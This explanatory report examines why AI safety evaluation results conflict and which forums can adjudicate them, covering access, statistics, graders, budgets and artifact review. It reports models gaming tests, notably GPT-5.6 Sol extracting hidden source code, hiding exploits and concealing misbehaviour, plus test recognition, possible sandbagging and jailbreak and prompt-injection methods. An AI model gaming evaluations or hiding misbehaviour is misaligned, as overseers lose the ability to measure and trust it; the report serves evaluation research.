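# Who settles disagreements over reported AI safety evaluation results

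## What a reported safety number is and who can dispute it

An AI safety evaluation is a test used to support a claim about how dangerous, well-behaved or well-protected an AI model is. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests before releasing a model. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Government institutes, nonprofits and firms under contract to the developer test the same models, as do university researchers, who mostly use the public version. These testers often publish different numbers for what looks like the same property of the same model.

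*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use outside test results to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. No public or private body has general authority to decide which of two conflicting results stands. Several forums can each settle part of a dispute, but most cannot compel anyone to act on their decisions.

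### From a test to a headline

A tester makes many choices before producing a safety number. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists the steps for outside evaluators in order: picking an objective, designing a protocol, experimenting with elicitation, writing the code, running the test and debugging it. Elicitation means drawing out the strongest performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can show.

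One example is a figure from June 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, set out to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model version was the final checkpoint, which is the model as saved at the end of training, and the test items were a suite of software tasks. For the harness, the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, memory, retries), METR used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the outcome and repeats.

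Every such test also has a budget that limits how many attempts the model gets, how long it may run, and how much text it may produce. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A score from such a test describes the model at one level of spending, and an attacker with more money may get further.

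Next, a grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether each response counts as a success. Finally, a rule combines the passes and failures into one figure. Some testers take an average, while METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how cheating was graded, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on that harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval so wide (13 to 11,400 hours) that the figure means little. METR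 considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR nonetheless said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the top risk level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. This is a safety claim, a conclusion drawn from evaluations and distinct from the score itself. METR based this claim on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Showing that 71 hours was the better estimate would have corrected the number but might well not have changed the claim.

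Developers take the same step in their system cards. OpenAI concluded that its GPT-5.6 models fell short of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity because, in testing, they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". No score translates directly into "many" or "hardened", so people at the company have to judge whether the results meet the definition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to have met the threshold.

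Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call a bare score descriptive and a safety claim normative. Under their rule, a statement becomes normative when its authors use it to support a release decision, or to argue that a threshold has or has not been crossed or that a safeguard is adequate. They also judge that developers publish less evidence as the stakes rise. Developers often release the test questions for an ordinary capability benchmark, but they publish almost no method that a reader could trace for a broad conclusion about systemic risk.

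Two parties can study much of the same evidence and still disagree about the claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that rerunning a benchmark could not resolve.

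Evaluators disagree about how well developers' safety claims can be checked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders try to verify or falsify these claims. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that this is the right starting point. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that company claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that investigators should first produce and publish far more concrete evidence. Her objection applies most to sweeping claims, since a specific claim such as "fewer than 5% of these attacks succeed" is fairly easy to falsify.

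### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Safety claims come in three kinds, and OpenAI's opening summary in the GPT-5.6 system card contains all of them.

A capability claim concerns what a model can do when testers try hard to make it do so. Testers therefore remove obstacles such as safety filters. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers biological knowledge and skills, OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block hazardous queries. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute also ran hacking tests with the cyber filters off to measure underlying capability. A low score can still reflect weak testing, and OpenAI recommends calling a result a lower bound when more effort would raise it.

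Tests of a safeguard claim leave the filters on and measure how well they work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test items, on which an attacker gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The result depends heavily on who is attacking and for how long. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure is useful for judging how much activity the filters stop, but readers can't tell from it how often a patient expert gets through.

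A behaviour claim is about what a model tends to do of its own accord. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, though absolute rates were low. Such claims are especially hard to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate behaviour claims.

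Evidence for one kind of claim can be worthless for another. A public chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens may have excellent safeguards, but the underlying model may still contain a dangerous amount of knowledge.

### Who sees what

The developer can see the whole record, including the model's parameters, training data and earlier versions, the logs of each run, and any unpublished results.

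A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models, usually with access the developer grants. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on custom data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals. Evaluators may also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

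*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

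Outside evaluators have gained more access since then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the older practice, in which outsiders often tested only a model's final version shortly before release. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had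 promised.

Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to share what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR kept the right to disclose that fact.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its current official name. It too usually needs the developer's cooperation to get access to a model before release. A regulator sees what its legal powers let it demand, and those powers differ between Europe and the United States.

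Academics sometimes get special access, but most work from public products and published documents. Outside replicators, researchers who repeat a test without any agreement with the developer, do the same. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version can mislead these researchers, because its guardrails may hide what the model can do and limits on use may keep samples too small for firm statistics. Outside researchers also face legal risk. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for outside AI evaluation. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, notes that people who probe ordinary software for security flaws already have protections that AI safety researchers lack.

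These differences also affect how much each party reveals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), attributes uneven disclosure among evaluators to their different positions and interests.

### Reproduction, replication and adjudication

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot with 200 dangerous requests and lets an attack program try each one five times. Eight requests get through, once each. The developer reports an attack success rate of 4% and, in the system card, calls the model adequately safeguarded. (Counted by attempts, the same log gives 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%.)

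A university lab obtains the same requests, attack program, grading rules and model version, reruns the test and gets nine successes, compared with eight in the original. Rerunning a test with the same materials to see whether the same number comes out is called reproduction. The difference between eight and nine is well within chance, so the lab's result is consistent with the original.

Another team writes 300 new requests and hires people skilled at breaking safeguards. They get 66 through, or 22%, so the original conclusion does not hold against attackers of that skill. Testing the same claim with new materials or by another team to see whether the conclusion holds is called replication.

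Neither team has made a mistake, but somebody has to decide what to do with both figures. Adjudication is the process of hearing conflicting results and deciding which one people may rely on, and for what. A panel might rule that the developer's 4% is sound for comparing this model with its predecessor on the same test, but that the developer may not cite it as evidence of protection against determined experts.

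Reproduction requires artifacts such as test items, code, logs, grading rules and the exact model version. To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark, Vishwarupe and colleagues would want the prompts, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and a version identifier. They say developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions to raters. Replication doesn't require these artifacts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors who use a different method to test whether a safety conclusion still holds. However, a developer can always respond to an unwelcome replication by saying that the other team tested something else.

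Outsiders can also review a test without rerunning it. When OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results, because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. Such a review can catch a bad method, but it doesn't produce a second number to compare with the reported one.

### Where a dispute can go

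No standing panel exists to hear the dispute in the invented example, and nothing would oblige the parties to appear before one. In practice, two parties rarely report the same test on the same model. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Such a body would discipline careless auditors but might not hear a dispute over a single score.

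The table lists the forums now available for disputes. A registry is a shared record of evaluations and results from many parties, kept in a common format.

| Forum | Who can start it | What evidence it sees | What it decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact review by a conference or journal | Authors who submit a paper | Code, data and test items, sometimes in confidence | Whether the artifacts are available, pass review or support the result | Nobody; the paper earns a badge or goes without |
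| Shared test software or a registry | Anyone able to run the test or submit a result | Scores and settings | Nothing; readers compare the entries | Nobody |
| AI safety institute | The institute, usually by agreement with the developer | Whatever access the developer grants, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute's own finding | Usually nobody |
| Third-party evaluator or auditor | Usually the developer, by contract | What the contract allows | Whether the evaluator agrees with the claim | Nobody beyond the contract |
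| Regulator | The regulator, sometimes after a complaint | What the law lets it demand | Whether the developer met a legal duty | The developer, subject to appeal |
| Court | A party with a legal claim, including a government | What the parties put before it | Whether someone broke the law, and the remedy | The parties |

Most of the testing expertise is in forums that cannot make binding decisions. Regulators and courts can bind a developer, but they decide legal questions, such as whether a company misled its customers. A judge could settle that question without deciding whether 4% or 22% is the better measure of the chatbot's safeguards. An outside researcher who tries to replicate the result is in the weakest position. The researcher can publish, submit to a registry or complain to a regulator, but has no general right to obtain the developer's logs, which would explain the gap between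 the two figures.

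## Why two competent testers get different numbers

Two careful testers can examine the same model and publish different figures without either having made a mistake. Anyone deciding which figure to rely on should first find out where the difference comes from. Seven causes are common, and it makes sense to check them in this order:

1. chance
2. a different model version or safeguard setting
3. a different harness or budget, including the number of attempts
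4. a different grader
5. different treatment of cheating by the model
6. test items that leaked before or during the test
7. a model that recognises the test

An adjudicator can check whether chance could explain the difference using only the published counts. To compare settings, graders and the treatment of cheating, the adjudicator needs records that the testers may not have published. Even with full access, the adjudicator may still be unable to tell whether test items leaked into the model's training data or whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

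### Chance

Suppose one tester records 10 successful attacks in 500 attempts (2%) and another records 12 in 200 (6%). A two-proportion test estimates how often a gap of this size would appear if both testers were sampling from one underlying rate. Pooling the results gives 22 successes in 700 attempts, or 3.14%. The standard error, which measures how far luck would typically push the two rates apart, is

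√(0.0314 × 0.9686 × (1/500 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0146

Dividing the gap of 0.04 by 0.0146 gives a z-score of about 2.7. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the convention that a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap this large about six times in a thousand, so the adjudicator should look for another cause.

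If the second tester had made only 50 attempts and succeeded in 3, the rate would still be 6%, but z would fall to about 1.8. The two testers may really have measured different things, but these counts can't show it. At such small numbers the z-score is itself only a rough guide. It implies that chance would produce so large a gap about 8% of the time, while an exact calculation gives about 11%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result that justifies those error bars.)

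The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Test items often come in families, such as several questions about one passage or several variants of one attack, and a model that fails on one tends to fail on the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such families can make the standard error more than three times as large. In the example above, tripling the standard error would cut the z-score from 2.7 to 0.9, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. But when two testers have used the same items, comparing the results item by item removes the variation in difficulty and can detect smaller differences.

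On simple tests, chance can account for all the disagreement. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The research group Epoch AI compared reported scores on it with scores from its own runs, using one model from each of eight developers. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and Epoch's score was higher for two of the eight models. None of the differences was statistically significant.

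This is good evidence that developers do not routinely inflate such scores, though it has limits. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and about 3 points, so a four-point exaggeration could have gone unnoticed. GPQA also has an answer key, so testers have little to disagree about. In separate work, Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model and got GPQA averages from 74% to 80%. Even that spread was within the random error for a test of 198 questions.

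A result of zero needs separate treatment because the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain. If the true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. Zero successes in 50 attempts therefore rule out rates above about 6%, and zero in 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. A model with a true rate of 2% would still show zero successes in 50 attempts 36% of the time.

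Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result would rule out success rates above about 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario may well go the same way, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit covers attacks unlike those tested, and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* contrasts the commissioned test's 0.00% with the 60% to 80% success rates that an outside researcher reported from a few sets of five runs.

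### Model version and safeguard settings

Two testers can report results under the same model name but have tested versions of different ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for the model to attack. It completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, including the earlier checkpoint, in 3 of 10.

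Ten attempts is a small sample. GPT-5.5 completed the easier range in 3 of 10 attempts, and chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6 out of 10.

Safeguard settings can affect results even more. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reported no successful prompt injections in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this holds only with a setting called Auto Mode turned on. A tester whose injection succeeded with Auto Mode off would not have contradicted the system card. In capability tests, by contrast, a model that refuses dangerous tasks will score below its real ability. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many samples refusals have spoiled.

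A model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting services, kept everything else constant, and found that every model's score varied between services. Some services returned empty or cut-off answers. Others returned error messages, which Epoch counted as failures for this experiment. With one service, the setting that controls how long the model reasons never reached the model, so the scores for "low", "medium" and "high" were the same. In a dangerous-capability test, faults like these would make a model look safer than it is.

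### Harness and budget

Once the testers have confirmed that they used the same model, the adjudicator should compare the software around it, called the harness. Epoch found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

An older dispute over a safety report involved RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, noticed that on part of RE-Bench Anthropic had reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for its next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic did say that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected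 that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but the published figures are not enough to establish the cause.

Several causes can also act at the same time. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems developed by Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the set of problems had changed too. OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness and more computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate these effects, because the earlier model was not available to the public.

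The most common budget limit is the number of tokens that a model may use. Larger token budgets often improve results, as with AISI's gain of up to 59%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of its cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also describes tests by the security company Irregular, which limited turns instead of tokens and likewise found that larger budgets raised success rates. But on a set of health questions, every model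 AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

A low token budget can still be a sensible choice. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress over time, because it makes older and newer models comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The right setup depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest credible harness for estimating what one model can do, so two testers who follow this advice for different purposes will get different numbers.

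### One attempt or many

The number of attempts is also part of the budget. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A developer could report a 2% attack success rate and an outside team 64%, and both could be right, because the first figure is for a single attempt and the second is for 50.

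Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates are probably lower because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half the items in a test have a 4% success rate per attempt and the other half can't be broken. The average rate is 2%, and the formula for independent attempts would give 64% after 50 attempts, but the attacker will have broken only about 43% of the items. An adjudicator therefore can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate with the formula alone, and needs the results for each item.

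Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, without any special attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Their strictest grader found no harmful answers when the model gave one response per request, but found at least one for half the requests when it gave 100 responses to each. In another experiment, with a different model, one attack method went from leading another by 32 percentage points to trailing it by 50 after the team changed how many responses and searches the methods could use.

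Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates go wrong in this way. In their account, a reported rate estimates some underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among all similar patients. Two rates can be compared fairly if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Chouldechova and colleagues found that attack studies often make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

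One study reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for a rival. The rival method optimised its attack over 500 steps but then sampled only one response per request. The winning method sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

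Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the sampling became more random. Most of the improvement had come from counting the best of many responses. They also repeated each of a set of plain requests 50 times and succeeded on 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks on the same model, although the two studies did not use identical graders.

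These experiments used Llama 2, which is several years old, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the argument. Many testers attack a model only to find out whether a weakness exists, and a single working attack answers that question, however many attempts it took.

### The grader

Two testers can report different rates even when they grade identical responses. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They tested three open models on 50 requests each and graded the responses in three ways. The simplest grader looked for phrases such as refusals and counted a response as a success if it found none. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases. The rate was 2.7% when a language model graded the same responses by following written scoring instructions and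 checking whether the answers were specific and convincing.

A closer look at one of the three models showed why. In 31 of its 50 final responses, the model had translated the request back into English without either refusing it or helping with it.

The keyword grader was clearly too lenient in this case, but graders can't always be ranked from lenient to strict. A third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack a 62.7% success rate. For another attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier recorded no successes, while the language model recorded a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone can't show which grader is wrong. To find out, people would have to label the individual responses independently.

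Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grader errors in the simplest case, with one response per request. On average,

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly judges 80% of each model's responses. For the first model, the grader catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, although the only difference is in the grader's mistakes.

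False alarms distort the reported rate most when real successes are rare, as they should be for a well-protected model. If the true rate is 1% and the grader catches every success but wrongly flags 3% of failures, the reported rate will be about 4%, and three-quarters of the reported successes will be mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared easier to break than Claude Haiku with a rule-based grader, by 40% to 24%. With a grader based on ChatGPT, the order was reversed, with 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku.

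Sometimes the test items are flawed. One earlier study assembled 160 prompts that supposedly violated AI companies' usage policies, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activity and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even if compliance is graded perfectly, such prompts produce a misleading safety score, because a model can comply with many of them without doing harm.

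### How testers score cheating

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code and hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

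To get a time horizon, METR models the probability that an AI system succeeds at a task as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person would need for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly 50%. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the recorded passes and failures.

The long tasks strongly influence h, and they were among the tasks where the treatment of cheating mattered, so the same runs gave 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure and more than 270 hours with it scored as success. No task in the suite would take a person more than 30 hours, so the higher figure extrapolates far beyond the data. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the resulting estimate of 71 hours therefore had a very wide interval.

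The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate, 5 to 40 hours, covers only the chance variation in which tasks and runs METR had. The calculation counts cheating as failure, so the interval doesn't show that 270 hours is very unlikely, and it can't help anyone decide whether that rule is right.

The rule also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. The same problem had come up on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says METR first estimated about 13 hours for that model, then lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers found successes that came from cheating.

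Detecting cheating is partly a matter of judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then has several people review them. Another team might flag different runs. METR also believes that harness prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another team's tests might produce more or less cheating.

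METR set out to measure how long a software task the model can complete, and scoring cheating as failure seems the most sensible rule for that purpose. A model that reads the answer from a hidden file has not shown that it could do 20 hours of programming. But it has shown a different ability that matters for safety, because a model that can find holes in a test environment may be able to find them elsewhere. An evaluator could reasonably report the cheating rate separately.

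The choice of statistical model can also change the figures, even when everyone agrees on which runs passed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the organisation's own curve fitting lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower some of them by up to 35%. In one experiment, the analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Most of these alternative estimates fall within METR's published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

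### Leaked test items

A model may do well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data, or because it found them on the web during the test. A tester who uses public questions can therefore get a higher capability score than one who uses private questions, even with the same model, harness and grader. In a test of safeguards, using published attacks could make the measured attack success rate too low, because the developer may have trained its filters on them. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios from Anthropic, which guards against this.

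METR has checked how much the public tasks in its own suite affect its results. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changes the time horizon of most models by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, however, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A drop that large could mean that the model had been trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench tasks, which involve optimising code, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. METR's analyst concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that a handful of tasks had had a large effect.

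A gap between scores on public and private items is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of a leak. Evaluators can also check whether the model can recite details of a task it should never have seen, but only the developer can search the training data.

Some test items are broken. A file may be missing, or the grading rules may require something that isn't in the instructions. OpenAI considers such faults common enough that every evaluator should check for them. If one tester repairs or removes the broken items and another leaves them in, their scores will differ. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties.

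### A model that recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do. If one tester's scenario looks artificial and another's looks like ordinary work, the two testers may get different results even if everything else matches.

Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, such signs appeared in about half the samples that gave the model a reason to underperform, but in none of the counterfactual samples used for comparison. The suspicion doesn't seem to have lowered the model's score, but it makes the result harder to interpret because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without it.

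METR saw a similar difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about the test environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour in ways that were easy to spot, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, if a second tester finds a lower rate of bad behaviour, the model isn't necessarily safer. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't settle the matter and evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

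### What rerunning can settle

Disagreements caused by chance are the easiest to settle, because the testers can make more attempts. Each tester would need roughly 400 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 2% and 6%.

If the testers used different versions, settings, harnesses or budgets, they can look for the cause of the gap by changing one thing at a time. For the invented chatbot, the developer got 4% and the outside experts got 22%. The experts could try the developer's 200 requests, and the developer could run its attack program on the experts' 300 new ones. If the experts again reached about 22% and the program stayed near 4%, the attackers would explain the difference. If both rates were high on the experts' requests and low on the developer's, the requests would explain it.

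A dispute about graders may not require another run. The testers can have people label a sample of the saved responses and see which grader agrees with their labels more often. This works only if somebody kept the responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that errors are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers logged their data in great detail. If the testers suspect a leak, they can write new items, but they have to make sure the new items are no harder than the old ones.

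Repeating the tests would not settle other disagreements. Somebody has to decide whether a safeguard should withstand one attempt or fifty, and the answer depends on the product. A company can suspend a customer who keeps trying to break its chatbot, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful help, how much money an attacker is likely to spend, and whether a capability score should include successes achieved by cheating. If a model detects that it is being tested, it will probably do so again in a rerun and get the same score, so the adjudicator still has to judge how the model would behave in real use.

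## Artifact review by conferences and journals

A dispute over a harness or a grader is easier to settle when both testers have kept their materials and will share them. Many computer science conferences have a process for this called artifact review or artifact evaluation, in which a committee examines the code and data behind a paper. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces it to a software engineering conference that introduced it as a voluntary step in 2011. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many conference papers, has since created badges for papers that pass.

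### What reviewers run and what a badge certifies

Artifact review normally begins after a conference accepts a paper. The organisers invite the authors to submit their code, data and instructions, and a separate committee tries to run at least some of the experiments. At CC, a conference on compilers, the outcome doesn't affect whether the paper is published. cTuning (2018), a group that helped write the ACM's badge policy, gave reviewers two to three weeks and let them exchange anonymous messages with the authors when something broke. The stated purpose was to help authors pass, so the process is poorly suited to settling disputes between hostile parties.

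The table follows the criteria of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that bases its badges on the ACM's.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The materials are in a permanent public archive | Whether they work; they may even contradict the paper |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The materials run, and are relevant, documented and reasonably complete | Whether the paper's numbers are right, and whether the public can get the materials |
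| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The materials are also good enough for others to build on | Whether the paper's numbers are right |
| Results Validated: Reproduced | Another team got the main results, within an acceptable tolerance, using the authors' materials | Whether both runs share a flaw |
| Results Validated: Replicated | Another team got the main results without the authors' materials | Whether the results hold in other settings |

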